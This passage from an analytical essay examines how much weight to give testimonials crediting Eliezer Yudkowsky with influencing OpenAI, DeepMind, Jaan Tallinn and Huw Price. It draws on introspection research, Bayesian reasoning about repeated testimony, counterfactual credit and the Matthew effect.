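### Praise for the 2025 book

Emmett Shear was the only person on the full list of endorsements for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) who had run a leading AI company, and he was interim chief executive of OpenAI for only a few days. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares explain in plain terms why the current path is "extremely dangerous". He praised the book but didn't say that they had convinced him, so his endorsement doesn't credit them for his views.

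The exact wording of these endorsements can't be relied on much, because it can differ between sources. A shorter list on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* words Shear's sentence slightly differently. The endorsement from R. P. Eddy, a former White House official, originally began "I wish this wasn't real", according to MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, but the website's version begins "This is our warning".

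Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, called the book the most important of the decade. Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, also endorsed it, pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares had been writing about the risks since before the AI industry existed in its present form. Price was answering people who dismiss such warnings as advertising, and he made a good point, but he credited Yudkowsky and Soares with being early and independent, which doesn't show that anyone acted on what they wrote.

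Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and *AI 2027*'s lead author, predicted that readers would one day admit that "we all should have listened" to Yudkowsky and Soares. He plainly admires them, but his comment suggests he thinks they had too little influence.

Grimes, the musician who had posed with Yudkowsky and Altman, wrote that she sometimes forgets how little time people may have left to decide their future, until she comes across the authors' work and remembers. Her statement comes closest on the list to a claim of having been persuaded. But she was neither running an AI company nor known as one of the institute's main donors, so it isn't evidence about the people who paid for or built AI.

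Tallinn is not on the list, although he has credited Yudkowsky more often than anyone else. His absence is not evidence that he had changed his mind, since he endorsed Yudkowsky's judgement again the following year. MIRI also reported that many American officials and their staff declined to comment on the book in public, often after praising it in private.

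## What a statement of credit can prove

When Altman calls Yudkowsky critical to OpenAI, or Tallinn says that Yudkowsky brought him into the subject of AI risk, it is tempting to conclude that the AI industry would look different without him. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The speaker means what he says.
2. He knows what caused his belief or decision.
3. When several people credit Yudkowsky, they do so independently of one another.
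4. Yudkowsky's part made a difference to what happened.
5. The people who credit him are typical of those who funded or founded AI companies.

Altman may have been teasing when he credited Yudkowsky, and Tallinn may have been generous to a friend. Even an honest speaker can be wrong about why he believes something. The best way to check a speaker's sincerity is to look for statements he made before he had much to gain. NonZero Newsletter cites Altman's 2015 blog post for this reason, but the post supports his sincerity about the danger more than his sincerity about who alerted him to it. He recommended Bostrom at the time and didn't publicly credit Yudkowsky until eight years later.

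### Do people know what changed their minds?

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), gives the best-known reason to doubt a statement of credit. It argues that people who explain their own behaviour often cannot observe its cause, so they work out what would plausibly make someone act that way, much as an outsider would, and sincerely give that as their reason.

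In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when asked about it directly.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged problems with some of their studies. The shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only part of the cause, so a shopper could have been right that something else mattered more. Choosing stockings is also very different from deciding what to do with a fortune.

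An older experiment they describe is closer to Tallinn's situation, because its subjects were trying to say where an idea had come from. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even when he pressed them. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

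A donor could make the same mistake. If Yudkowsky's essays impressed him one year and a colleague's passing remark convinced him the next, he might remember the essays and forget the remark.

Readers can also misjudge how a particular text affected them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut one or two descriptive passages from some of the copies. The cuts did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read a passage about a messy crib thought it had made the scene more moving. Students whose copies lacked the passage predicted much the same effect, so the readers' explanations were no more accurate than the guesses of people who hadn't read it.

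This suggests that a statement of credit is better evidence when it includes details that would be hard to guess. Anyone could guess that a donor who worries about AI got the worry from a famous writer on the subject, but it would be much harder to guess that Tallinn wrote software to put the essays in order, or that he still needed a meeting. He can report those details from memory, without any special insight into his own mind. They show that he took the essays seriously, although they don't prove that the essays convinced him.

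People can also miss influences that did affect them. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight tests like this, the word pairs raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. A founder who spent years among Yudkowsky's readers could similarly pick up some of his ideas and sincerely credit nobody.

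Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and would plausibly have that effect. A thousand essays and a four-hour meeting meet both conditions, so Tallinn is in a better position than the shoppers to know what influenced him. Altman may be just as right about how he became interested in AGI, but he gave no details that anyone could check.

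Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. The critics reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that people had some access to those processes. They suggested that researchers should study when people know their own reasons instead of arguing over whether they ever do.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, makes a different criticism, that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning and remembering. On this view, a shopper might accurately observe her own deciding and still not know that the stockings' position had affected it. This may answer the doubts about introspection, but it doesn't help statements of credit much, because when Tallinn explains in 2026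 what convinced him in 2009, he is naming a cause from memory.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Someone who credits Yudkowsky with changing their mind also has to remember what they thought before. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that shows how poorly people can remember their earlier views. The experimenters asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to more distant schools to achieve racial integration.

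One or two weeks later, the students discussed busing in groups. Each group had three students who agreed with one another and a fourth whom the experimenters had secretly prepared to argue the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers. On average, the converted students remembered having opposed busing all along. No one reported that the discussion had changed his position. Students in a comparison group remembered their old opinions accurately.

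Bem and McConnell had found something similar in 1970, when they asked people to write essays against their own views. Writing the essays shifted people's opinions, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions.

In both experiments, people failed to notice that someone or something had persuaded them. A person who says "I used to think otherwise, and he changed my mind" has avoided that mistake, which counts a little in Tallinn's favour. The same research makes it harder to trust founders who remember always worrying about AI, because they may have forgotten who made them worry.

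But people could also remember a conversion as bigger than it was. Rationalists admire people who change their minds in response to arguments, so someone who often tells them his story may come to remember more doubt than he had. The best check is a record from before the change. Karnofsky published his objections to Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, so nobody needs to rely on his memory of them. Tallinn seems to have left no comparable record from before 2009, which makes it hard to tell how sceptical he was.

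### One remark, many reports

Altman's praise shows how one person's statement can look like statements from several people. He wrote his post on 3 February 2023, and Smoking Robot reproduced it that month with its date. A journalist then combined part of the post with Altman's tweet about the Nobel Peace Prize, in a newsletter that *Open AI Dangerous Technology* copied. When the journalist asked both men about it, Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment.

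The remarks reached many more people through *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025), a profile of Yudkowsky that *The New York Times* published on 12 September. *DoomsdAI*, a reprint on the Indian news site DT Next, includes both Altman's phrase "critical in the decision" and his suggestion about the prize. Five weeks after the profile, Ball (2025) repeated the phrase in *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Spectator*. *The Spectator Australia* published the same review that day under the same title (*The end is nigh*, 2025). Ten days later, Watkins (2025) mentioned the Nobel Prize in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, in the *New Statesman*.

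None of these three writers dates Altman's remarks or mentions Twitter, and the wording became stronger as they passed it on. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky might "someday" deserve the prize. The profile left out "someday", and Watkins wrote that Altman had suggested Yudkowsky does deserve it. All three also omitted Altman's claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, the part most likely to hurt Yudkowsky. Without that claim, the remark looks like simple praise, though it may have been partly a taunt.

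These reports confirm that Altman praised Yudkowsky, which nobody seems to dispute, but they don't add another witness to OpenAI's founding. Ball may have taken the phrase from the profile or from the original post. Either way, Altman is the only one of these sources who took part in the decision, so if he was wrong, everyone who repeats his claim is wrong too.

Good journalists check what they print, so a report can add evidence if its writer spoke to someone else who was there. The *New York Times* profile may do this for DeepMind. It states as fact that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel in 2010, and it appeared about six months before Mallaby's biography, so the story doesn't depend on Mallaby alone. But the profile's writer, who had talked with Yudkowsky several times, doesn't say who told him. If he and Mallaby both heard the story from Yudkowsky, or both heard it from Legg,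 there is still only one witness.

The 2023 newsletter has the same problem. It says that Yudkowsky helped convince Musk to take AI risk seriously but gives no source. The claim could be new testimony from someone who knew Musk, or it could have repeated a story that was already circulating.

The profile does offer new testimony of another kind. Its author writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, rather sheepishly, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began publishing this long work of fan fiction in 2010 to teach his ideas about reasoning. Each employee is describing a separate decision, so each statement adds evidence, while quoting Altman again does not. But the statements are evidence about who went to work for the companies, and provide little evidence about why anyone founded them.

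Tallinn's five accounts are a milder case of repetition. The story has stayed fairly stable over many years, so he probably didn't invent it recently. But if he misunderstood his own reasons in 2009, he could have repeated the mistake each time.

### How much should a statement of credit change someone's mind?

This example, with illustrative figures, shows how badly repetition can mislead. Suppose a historian is studying 100 claims that a writer was critical to the founding of a company, and 20 of them are true. Before she hears any testimony, she should give each claim a probability of 20%. Suppose founders confirm 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, because some founders flatter, exaggerate or misremember. A founder is therefore three times as likely to confirm a claim if it is true.

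The founders will confirm 12 of the 20 true claims and 16 of the 80 false ones, so 12 of the 28 confirmed claims are true. Their testimony raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 43%, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and is easier to extend. The historian starts with the odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. She multiplies the odds by 3 for each independent statement, then divides the new odds by the new odds plus one to get the updated probability.

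| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No testimony | 0.25 | 20% |
| One founder's statement | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Two founders' independent statements | 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Five articles repeating one founder's statement | 0.75 | 43% |
| The same five articles, wrongly treated as independent | 0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75 | 98% |

A reader who counts each of the five articles as separate evidence would become almost certain of a claim that is still probably false. Only the first article gave her evidence for the claim, and the other four showed that people had been reading it.

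Many real statements are partly independent. Suppose a second founder has heard the first one's story at a conference and tends to go along with it. His agreement might be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would raise the probability from 43% to 53%. Many of the people who discuss Yudkowsky's influence know one another, so partial independence may describe their testimony better than full independence.

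The example can't show how likely Altman is to be right, because nobody knows the right figures for Yudkowsky. One statement would have brought the historian to 14% if she had started at 5%, and to 75% if she had started at 50%. But counting Altman's remark five times is a mistake whatever the starting figure.

### Was Yudkowsky needed?

Suppose Altman is sincere and correctly remembers that Yudkowsky influenced him. Yudkowsky might still have made no difference to whether OpenAI existed.

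Suppose a college will admit a student if either of her two teachers recommends her. Both do, and she gets in. She would still have been admitted if only one had recommended her, so neither teacher alone had any counterfactual influence. But the college would have turned her down if neither had recommended her, so it would be odd to say that neither contributed.

Altman's concern about AI may have had two causes, each sufficient on its own. In early 2015 he recommended Bostrom's book and also discussed the AI-in-a-box experiments that Yudkowsky had made well known. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky each gave him enough reason to worry, he would have worried even if he had encountered only one of them. He could truthfully credit both, but someone who heard him credit Yudkowsky could wrongly conclude that OpenAI would not have existed without Yudkowsky.

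One way to share the credit is to imagine the causes arriving in a random order and credit whichever one first brings about the result. Each teacher would come first half the time, so each would get half the credit. This is fairer than giving neither of them any, but it assumes that they wrote independently. If one teacher based her letter on the other's, her letter might have been weaker without it. Bostrom's book may depend on Yudkowsky's work in the same way, since it discusses his ideas.

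In a 2022 debate about Yudkowsky, some people suggested that effective altruists might not have known much about Bayesian reasoning and similar ideas without his writing. One participant replied that he had met many of these ideas in college classes and books before he came across the movement. He thought that Yudkowsky's influence had been very significant, but that people could overstate it.

The opposite problem arises when a result needs several things at once. Suppose a company needs a founder with an idea, a donor and a leading scientist, and would fail if it lacked any one of them. All three are critical, but they can't each deserve all the credit, so "critical" doesn't mean "most important". Altman could be right that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI even if Musk and Sutskever were just as necessary.

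To know that Yudkowsky was critical, Altman would have to know what OpenAI's founders would have done without him. Altman can describe his own reasons in 2015, but he can only guess whether Musk would have agreed to the project anyway, or whether someone else would have made AGI seem urgent a year later. The founders' emails don't settle this, because they show what people decided but very little about what they would have decided in other circumstances.

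It is even harder to know that someone did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman would have to estimate how much later AGI would arrive without Yudkowsky, then do the same for every important researcher, investor and chip designer, including some at rival companies and others he may never have heard of. He would also have to subtract any delay Yudkowsky caused by persuading people to slow down.

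Participants remember things that outsiders would never find in documents, such as a conversation that removed someone's last doubt. That is a good reason to believe Altman when he says Yudkowsky got him interested in AGI. It gives much less support to his ranking of Yudkowsky's influence, because being present at one company's founding doesn't show how that company compares with everything else that sped up AI.

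### Who is missing from the list?

Anyone looking for people who credit Yudkowsky will find some. A list of them could make him seem responsible for the whole industry, even though founders such as Legg and Hassabis give other reasons for their interest in AI.

Whether the speakers are typical matters only for conclusions about founders or donors in general. A few companies have dominated the race to build AGI, so if Yudkowsky was needed for OpenAI, his influence would be important even if no other founder had read him.

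The list also leaves out people Yudkowsky persuaded not to build AI. A student who read his essays and gave up machine learning probably never founded a company, so interviewers are unlikely to ask what influenced her. Founders and investors are the easiest to find, and they are also the most likely to have sped up AI.

### Influence and being right

Yudkowsky could have influenced everyone on the list and still be wrong about AI. Writers often bring up his influence to suggest how seriously readers should take him. Ball begins his review by saying that most people who scream that the sky is falling can safely be ignored, but that Yudkowsky is different. Ball then mentions the introduction to DeepMind's first funder and Altman's statement crediting Yudkowsky. Watkins uses the same kind of evidence against him, listing Thiel, Musk and Altman among his connections and calling his admirers some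 of the worst people in the world.

Neither list helps readers decide whether advanced AI will kill them. Ball thought the book's argument was poorly developed because it skipped over why safeguards would fail. The journalist who profiled Yudkowsky for the *New York Times* calls his influence undeniable but puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%. When they first met, Yudkowsky told the journalist there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

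Effective altruists argued in 2022, after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" announcement, about how much weight to give his estimates. One critic proposed giving them no more weight than those of other established AI safety researchers. He accepted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the original arguments and had perhaps thought about them longer than anyone. But he also thought Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic, overconfident predictions. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade.

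The critic later admitted that he had used the examples that came to mind without checking whether they were typical, and had not done enough to weigh them against Yudkowsky's strengths. He still thought Yudkowsky's influence was irrelevant to how reliable his judgement was. In his thought experiment, Yudkowsky writes everything but publishes none of it, and a freak magnetic storm puts the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have influenced nobody, but his judgement would be just as reliable as it is now.

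A defender of Yudkowsky replied that exploring a new subject leads to more mistakes than forecasting next year's events, because there is less evidence to work from. He thought people should defer to Yudkowsky mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and less about exact probabilities. The critic answered that effective altruists already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%, and that originality was little help with that.

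The defender also argued that the movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence of his judgement than anything in the critic's list. How strong this evidence is depends on why people changed their minds. Karnofsky supports the defender's case, because he resisted the argument for years and accepted it only after outside experts had responded to it. But the critic thought that "Death With Dignity" had affected many people even though it contained little new argument, which suggests that some of them were relying on Yudkowsky's authority. Agreement based on trust in him adds no independent support for his estimate.

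## Why people give credit

People can credit Yudkowsky for reasons that have little to do with how much he influenced them, such as wanting to thank him or annoy him. They rarely explain their motives, but each motive makes some statements more likely than others. Readers can therefore get some idea of why people gave credit from what they said, when and to whom they said it, and what they lost or risked by saying it.

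### Eight possible motives

| Motive | Likely wording | Likely timing | Likely audience | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Personal and warm | Any time, often after a success | The person thanked and his friends | Very little |
| Keeping an honest record | Specific, with other people's contributions included | When someone asks, or gets the history wrong | Interviewers and critics | Some, if the details are unflattering |
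| Lending reputation to an argument | About the argument more than its author | While the argument is unpopular | Outsiders who distrust the source | The speaker's own standing |
| Justifying gifts | About results | Once the money is committed | Other donors | Very little |
| Showing membership | Familiar names, with little explanation | Whenever members meet | Other members | Some, if outsiders hear it |
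| Claiming a concern for safety | About danger, and how early the speaker saw it | When a company faces criticism | Officials, recruits and the public | Very little |
| Needling a critic | Praise for something the critic regrets | Soon after he has spoken out | The critic, in public | Looking petty |
| Assigning blame | About harm and who caused it | After something has gone wrong | The critic's opponents | Very little, unless the speaker helped |

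Tallinn seems to credit Yudkowsky partly because he cares about getting the history right. His 2026 account of how Yudkowsky persuaded him is personal and detailed enough to sound like gratitude, but in 2018 he attributed the idea of recursive self-improvement to I. J. Good and credited Yudkowsky with arguing for it clearly. If he only wanted to thank Yudkowsky, he could have left Good out. He has also corrected people who called him one of DeepMind's original backers, even though this made his own role look smaller. Karnofsky's 2016 account is an even clearer case of record-keeping, because he named several people and events and explained what each had changed.

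Tallinn had some reason to justify his gifts in 2011, when Karnofsky was asking whether the institute deserved money. But he admitted on that call that he knew little about its research output, which did little to help the institute's case. Open Philanthropy is a better example because it had judged MIRI's research unimpressive, so past influence gave it another reason to make the 2016 grant.

People who credit Yudkowsky at Lighthaven, as Tallinn did in 2026, also show that they belong there. Such credit can add to Yudkowsky's authority, since even *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the critical post from the 2022 debate, treats his early arguments as a reason to give his estimates weight. Showing membership is a weaker explanation for why AI company employees told a *New York Times* journalist that Yudkowsky's fan fiction had inspired their careers. The journalist says in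 the article, which DT Next reprinted, that he isn't a rationalist, and the employees seemed embarrassed to tell him.

An AI executive could credit Yudkowsky to show that they had worried about safety from the beginning. Altman's February 2023 post does little to show this, because it credits Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI and doesn't mention danger. Altman had addressed danger more directly in a December 2022 tweet, which *Open AI Dangerous Technology* quotes. He predicted "scary moments" on the way to AGI but said the benefits would make it worthwhile.

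A wish to needle Yudkowsky explains the February post better, since Altman praised him for something Yudkowsky regrets. But people can read this motive into almost anything. When Altman later posted the selfie with Yudkowsky and Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk, the newsletter Smoking Robot guessed that it was also a swipe at Musk, though it wasn't sure the photo was real.

Thiel's criticism of Yudkowsky in 2025 is the clearest example of blame. In a discussion that mentions Yudkowsky, NonZero Newsletter argues that people aren't morally responsible when their words inspire or provoke others to do things they don't support, but that it is still fair to ask whether the words made those things more likely. Someone could therefore say that Yudkowsky's warnings helped bring about OpenAI without holding him morally responsible for a company he never wanted.

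None of these motives shows that a statement is false. If a man who has disliked his neighbour for years reports him for hitting a parked car, the dislike may explain why he bothered to report it, but the neighbour may still have hit the car. To find out, the police should check the neighbour's bumper for paint. Similarly, Altman could have wanted to annoy Yudkowsky and still told the truth about him, since the truth can annoy someone at least as much as a lie.

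People with different motives can also say the same thing. A friend of Yudkowsky's and a careful historian might both say he introduced Tallinn to AI risk. The table can therefore make a motive more or less plausible, but establishing it requires evidence from the speaker, such as a private message or his own explanation. Tallinn has given such an explanation for one of the eight.

### How Tallinn lent his reputation

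In 2018 Nathan Labenz asked Tallinn how he used his social standing. Tallinn said that after finding no bugs in the arguments, he asked himself what he could contribute. His programming career had given him a "brand" as a side effect, and he could attach it to arguments he believed were true but people wouldn't take seriously without some reputation behind them. He thought this had worked pretty well.

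By this account, Tallinn had examined the arguments and believed them before he risked his name by promoting them, unlike a celebrity who may advertise a watch without liking it.

Labenz said Tallinn had brought the best ideas to places where the people behind them might not have been welcome. The ideas needed this help because they sounded strange. Labenz recalled that eight or ten years earlier, worrying publicly about AI going wrong had been too weird for a respected computer science professor.

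Tallinn was still adjusting the message to his audience in 2018. He thought unemployment was the strangest effect of AI that people could discuss in respectable settings, so he had begun to describe AI as a risk to the environment. He reasoned that this was easier to discuss internationally because everyone depends on the same air and temperature. By contrast, he thought a principle on human rights in a 2017 set of AI principles could keep Chinese participants from signing.

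This motive explains why Tallinn promoted the argument, but not why he credits Yudkowsky. Someone who wants sceptical outsiders to accept an argument has good reason not to mention an author they might dismiss. Tallinn gave Yudkowsky the most credit in front of effective altruists and rationalists, who already thought Yudkowsky was worth reading. Gratitude, or a wish to be accurate about where the argument came from, is a better explanation for that credit.

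### Who persuaded Huw Price?

As an example of reputation-lending, Tallinn cited Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre with him. According to Tallinn, Price had heard the arguments many times, and wrote that he started taking them seriously because someone with a reputation for being practical in software did.

Price's own account is milder. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an article for *The New York Times*, Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of the idea that machines might take over improving themselves, and he credits it to Good. But he had never met anyone who found it so urgent, "let alone anyone with their feet so firmly on the ground" in the software business. He was "intrigued, and also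 impressed" by Tallinn's commitment to doing something about it.

Price wrote that the case of AI had brought him into the subject, so Tallinn was right that the meeting mattered. But Price didn't say that Tallinn's reputation had convinced him, or that he had heard the arguments many times. Five years later, Tallinn remembered Price's statement as stronger than it was, in a way that suited Tallinn's own account of how his brand worked. He may simply have been summarising from memory.

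Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, and he already knew Martin Rees, who had warned for years about dangerous technology, especially biotechnology. He saw that he could bring Tallinn and Rees together. The centre depended on Tallinn's concern, Rees's standing and Price's decision to connect them, and also on Price and Tallinn happening to share a taxi.

Tallinn didn't bring Price round to his own view. Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been that day. His own argument has three steps:

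1. Human intelligence is the product of evolution under tight constraints. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on a limited supply of food, for example.
2. Human intelligence has stayed much the same for many thousands of years, and it is the main reason people dominate their surroundings.
3. Machines don't share those constraints, so they may soon do what brains do much faster and better. Nobody has shown that people would come through that change in good shape.

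Price asked people who deny that machines could ever get that far to say where AI would stop, whether at the level of a fish, an early mammal or something later, and what evolution did next that no machine could do. He also thought it made little difference whether machines could write philosophy or appreciate beauty, since they might control the world better than people do even if they could do neither.

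Slow progress by human engineers would be enough for all of this to happen. It doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, which was the idea that Tallinn said had persuaded him when he read Yudkowsky's posts. Price did borrow one idea from "people who worry about these things", that a machine with a simple goal, such as making furniture, might seize resources that people need to survive. This closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. Nick Bostrom popularised that version, which Yudkowsky claims is based on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas, according to DT Next. If Price's furniture example also came from Yudkowsky's idea, Yudkowsky contributed to the article even though Price didn't name him.

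*NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a link posted on *LessWrong* when Price's article appeared, shows how familiar the article's ideas were to Yudkowsky's readers. The poster had already heard everything in it on *LessWrong*, but was interested to see the subject get more mainstream attention.

Tallinn deserves the most credit for getting Price to act. Price had known of the argument without acting on it, so the argument alone was not enough. Tallinn added his own example, that of an experienced programmer who had looked for mistakes and still worried. A philosopher with no expertise in AI could reasonably treat that as evidence that the idea was not silly.

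Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit indirectly, because he had persuaded Tallinn. But he couldn't have offered Price the same evidence, because he had no record of building widely used software. The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*, a short biography, says Price became interested in existential risk after a chance meeting with Tallinn. Price told the story again on Dan Riley's podcast, as Riley's notes to *Episode 61* show. Someone who relied only on Price's own accounts of how he formed his views might never learn that Yudkowsky had indirectly influenced them.

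### Does it cost anything to credit Yudkowsky?

People usually find a statement more credible if making it harms the speaker's interests. Some courts accept certain second-hand statements on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

The sociologist Robert Merton used similar reasoning in his 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*. Nobel laureates had complained in interviews that famous scientists get too much credit. Merton gave their testimony extra weight because they benefited from the pattern, and he thought complaints from its victims might have been suspect. But a laureate who says he gets too much credit also looks modest, so the admission may have done him little harm.

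When giving credit has a downside for the speaker, that also screens out lies and flattery better than it screens out honest mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 claims about a writer, founders confirmed 12 true claims and 16 false ones. If confirming a claim became embarrassing, founders who were only flattering the writer would keep quiet, while those who believed the claim would still confirm it. If 12 of the 16 false confirmations were flattery, only 4 would remain, and 75% of the confirmed claims would be true. If only 4 were flattery, 12 honest mistakes would remain, and only 50% would be true. So a downside for the speaker makes a statement much better evidence only when people would otherwise have been lying or flattering.

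Tallinn risked less around 2010 than a professor would have, because he had sold his Skype shares and didn't need the approval of a university or a grant committee. But he was risking his reputation for practical good sense, which he wanted to use to support the cause. If people had decided that he had fallen in with cranks, his support would have been less useful.

That doesn't seem to have happened. When Price took him to dinner at Trinity College, Cambridge, Price's colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for helping them keep in touch with distant grandchildren.

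The risk also came mainly from supporting a strange subject. No surviving statement from 2010 or 2011 shows Tallinn crediting Yudkowsky by name with persuading him. When he did so in 2018 and 2026, his audiences were friendly and he had little to lose. In principle, he risked a little more by endorsing Yudkowsky's judgement in 2026, because Yudkowsky wants to shut down companies in which Tallinn holds shares.

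Altman's post could have harmed him in 2023, because he was calling Yudkowsky important to OpenAI's history while Yudkowsky was telling people that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone. A worried official or a new employee might have read Yudkowsky as a result.

Altman credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI, which Altman wanted to build and Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. This way he could look generous towards a critic while suggesting that the critic had helped to create what he opposed. Altman didn't say that Yudkowsky was right about the danger, or that OpenAI had failed to answer him. Either admission would have been much more damaging.

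Praising a critic can therefore be useful to a company, and Yudkowsky's opposition to Altman doesn't by itself make Altman's post strong evidence. If Altman hoped to soften Yudkowsky's opinion of OpenAI, he failed. According to DT Next, Yudkowsky said in 2025 that every AI company should be shut down and that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack".

### The Matthew effect

Even a speaker with no motive to exaggerate may give Yudkowsky credit that belongs partly to other people. Merton found that well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, especially when they work together or make the same discovery separately. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. One Nobel laureate said in an interview that he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas, because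 people assumed the ideas were his when he mentioned them.

The paper is itself an example of what it describes. The interviews came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's research, and Merton later admitted that he had relied on that research so heavily that she should have been his co-author. He repeated this in 1988 in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*.

The same essay describes two papers by the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who shared the work fully and published both in one issue of a journal. Hubby's name came first on the paper about their method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper about their results. Other scientists cited the method paper about 310 times and the results paper about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, because Lewontin was much better known among the geneticists who read the papers. Some readers may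 also have needed the results more than the method.

Some staff at Yudkowsky's institute made contributions that are easy to overlook. For example, Michael Vassar moderated the 2009 Summit panel with Thiel, but people who retell DeepMind's story are more likely to remember that Yudkowsky knew Thiel. Similarly, a reader who got an idea from Robin Hanson or a commenter on *Overcoming Bias* could easily remember it years later as Yudkowsky's.

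The *New York Times* profile calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Yudkowsky's new book" before it mentions his co-author, Nate Soares. This is natural in an article about Yudkowsky, but it initially gives readers the impression that he wrote the book alone. Soares joked to the journalist that Yudkowsky had written 300% of the book and that he himself had written "another negative 200%". If the joke is roughly accurate, Soares cut a lot of text, which readers can't see in the finished book.

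The credit Yudkowsky gets is a Matthew effect only if other people's contributions were comparable to his. If he did most of the work of persuading Tallinn, in his essays and at their meeting, he should get most of the credit.

The effect can also work against Yudkowsky, because fame depends on the audience. Merton writes that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95% of the credit for some experiments on rice. Because Roy had no doctorate, Haldane expected others to dismiss the work or credit it to Haldane himself. Yudkowsky has no degree. He is famous among rationalists, but *New York Times* readers in 2013 were more likely to know of Skype than of Yudkowsky, and Price credited Good and Tallinn in his article.

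*The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) discusses why scientists keep giving credit this way if they believe it is unfair. One reason is that a famous name draws attention. A laureate told Zuckerman that if he left his name off a student's paper, it might go unread, but if he put it on, the student wouldn't get enough credit.

The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* gives a more extreme case. Someone accidentally left the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name off a paper he had submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee took it for the work of a crank and rejected it, then accepted it after learning who wrote it.

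Tallinn's reputation had much the same effects. It got people to listen to an argument they might have ignored from Yudkowsky, but some of them then gave Tallinn the credit.

Tallinn may tend to look for one person to credit. At the 2011 Singularity Summit he told the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Tallinn concluded that an individual, not society, had made history. Someone who thinks like this may name a single writer when asked how he came to a subject, even if several people helped. But Tallinn doesn't always credit one person. In his call with Karnofsky that same year, he credited the institute.
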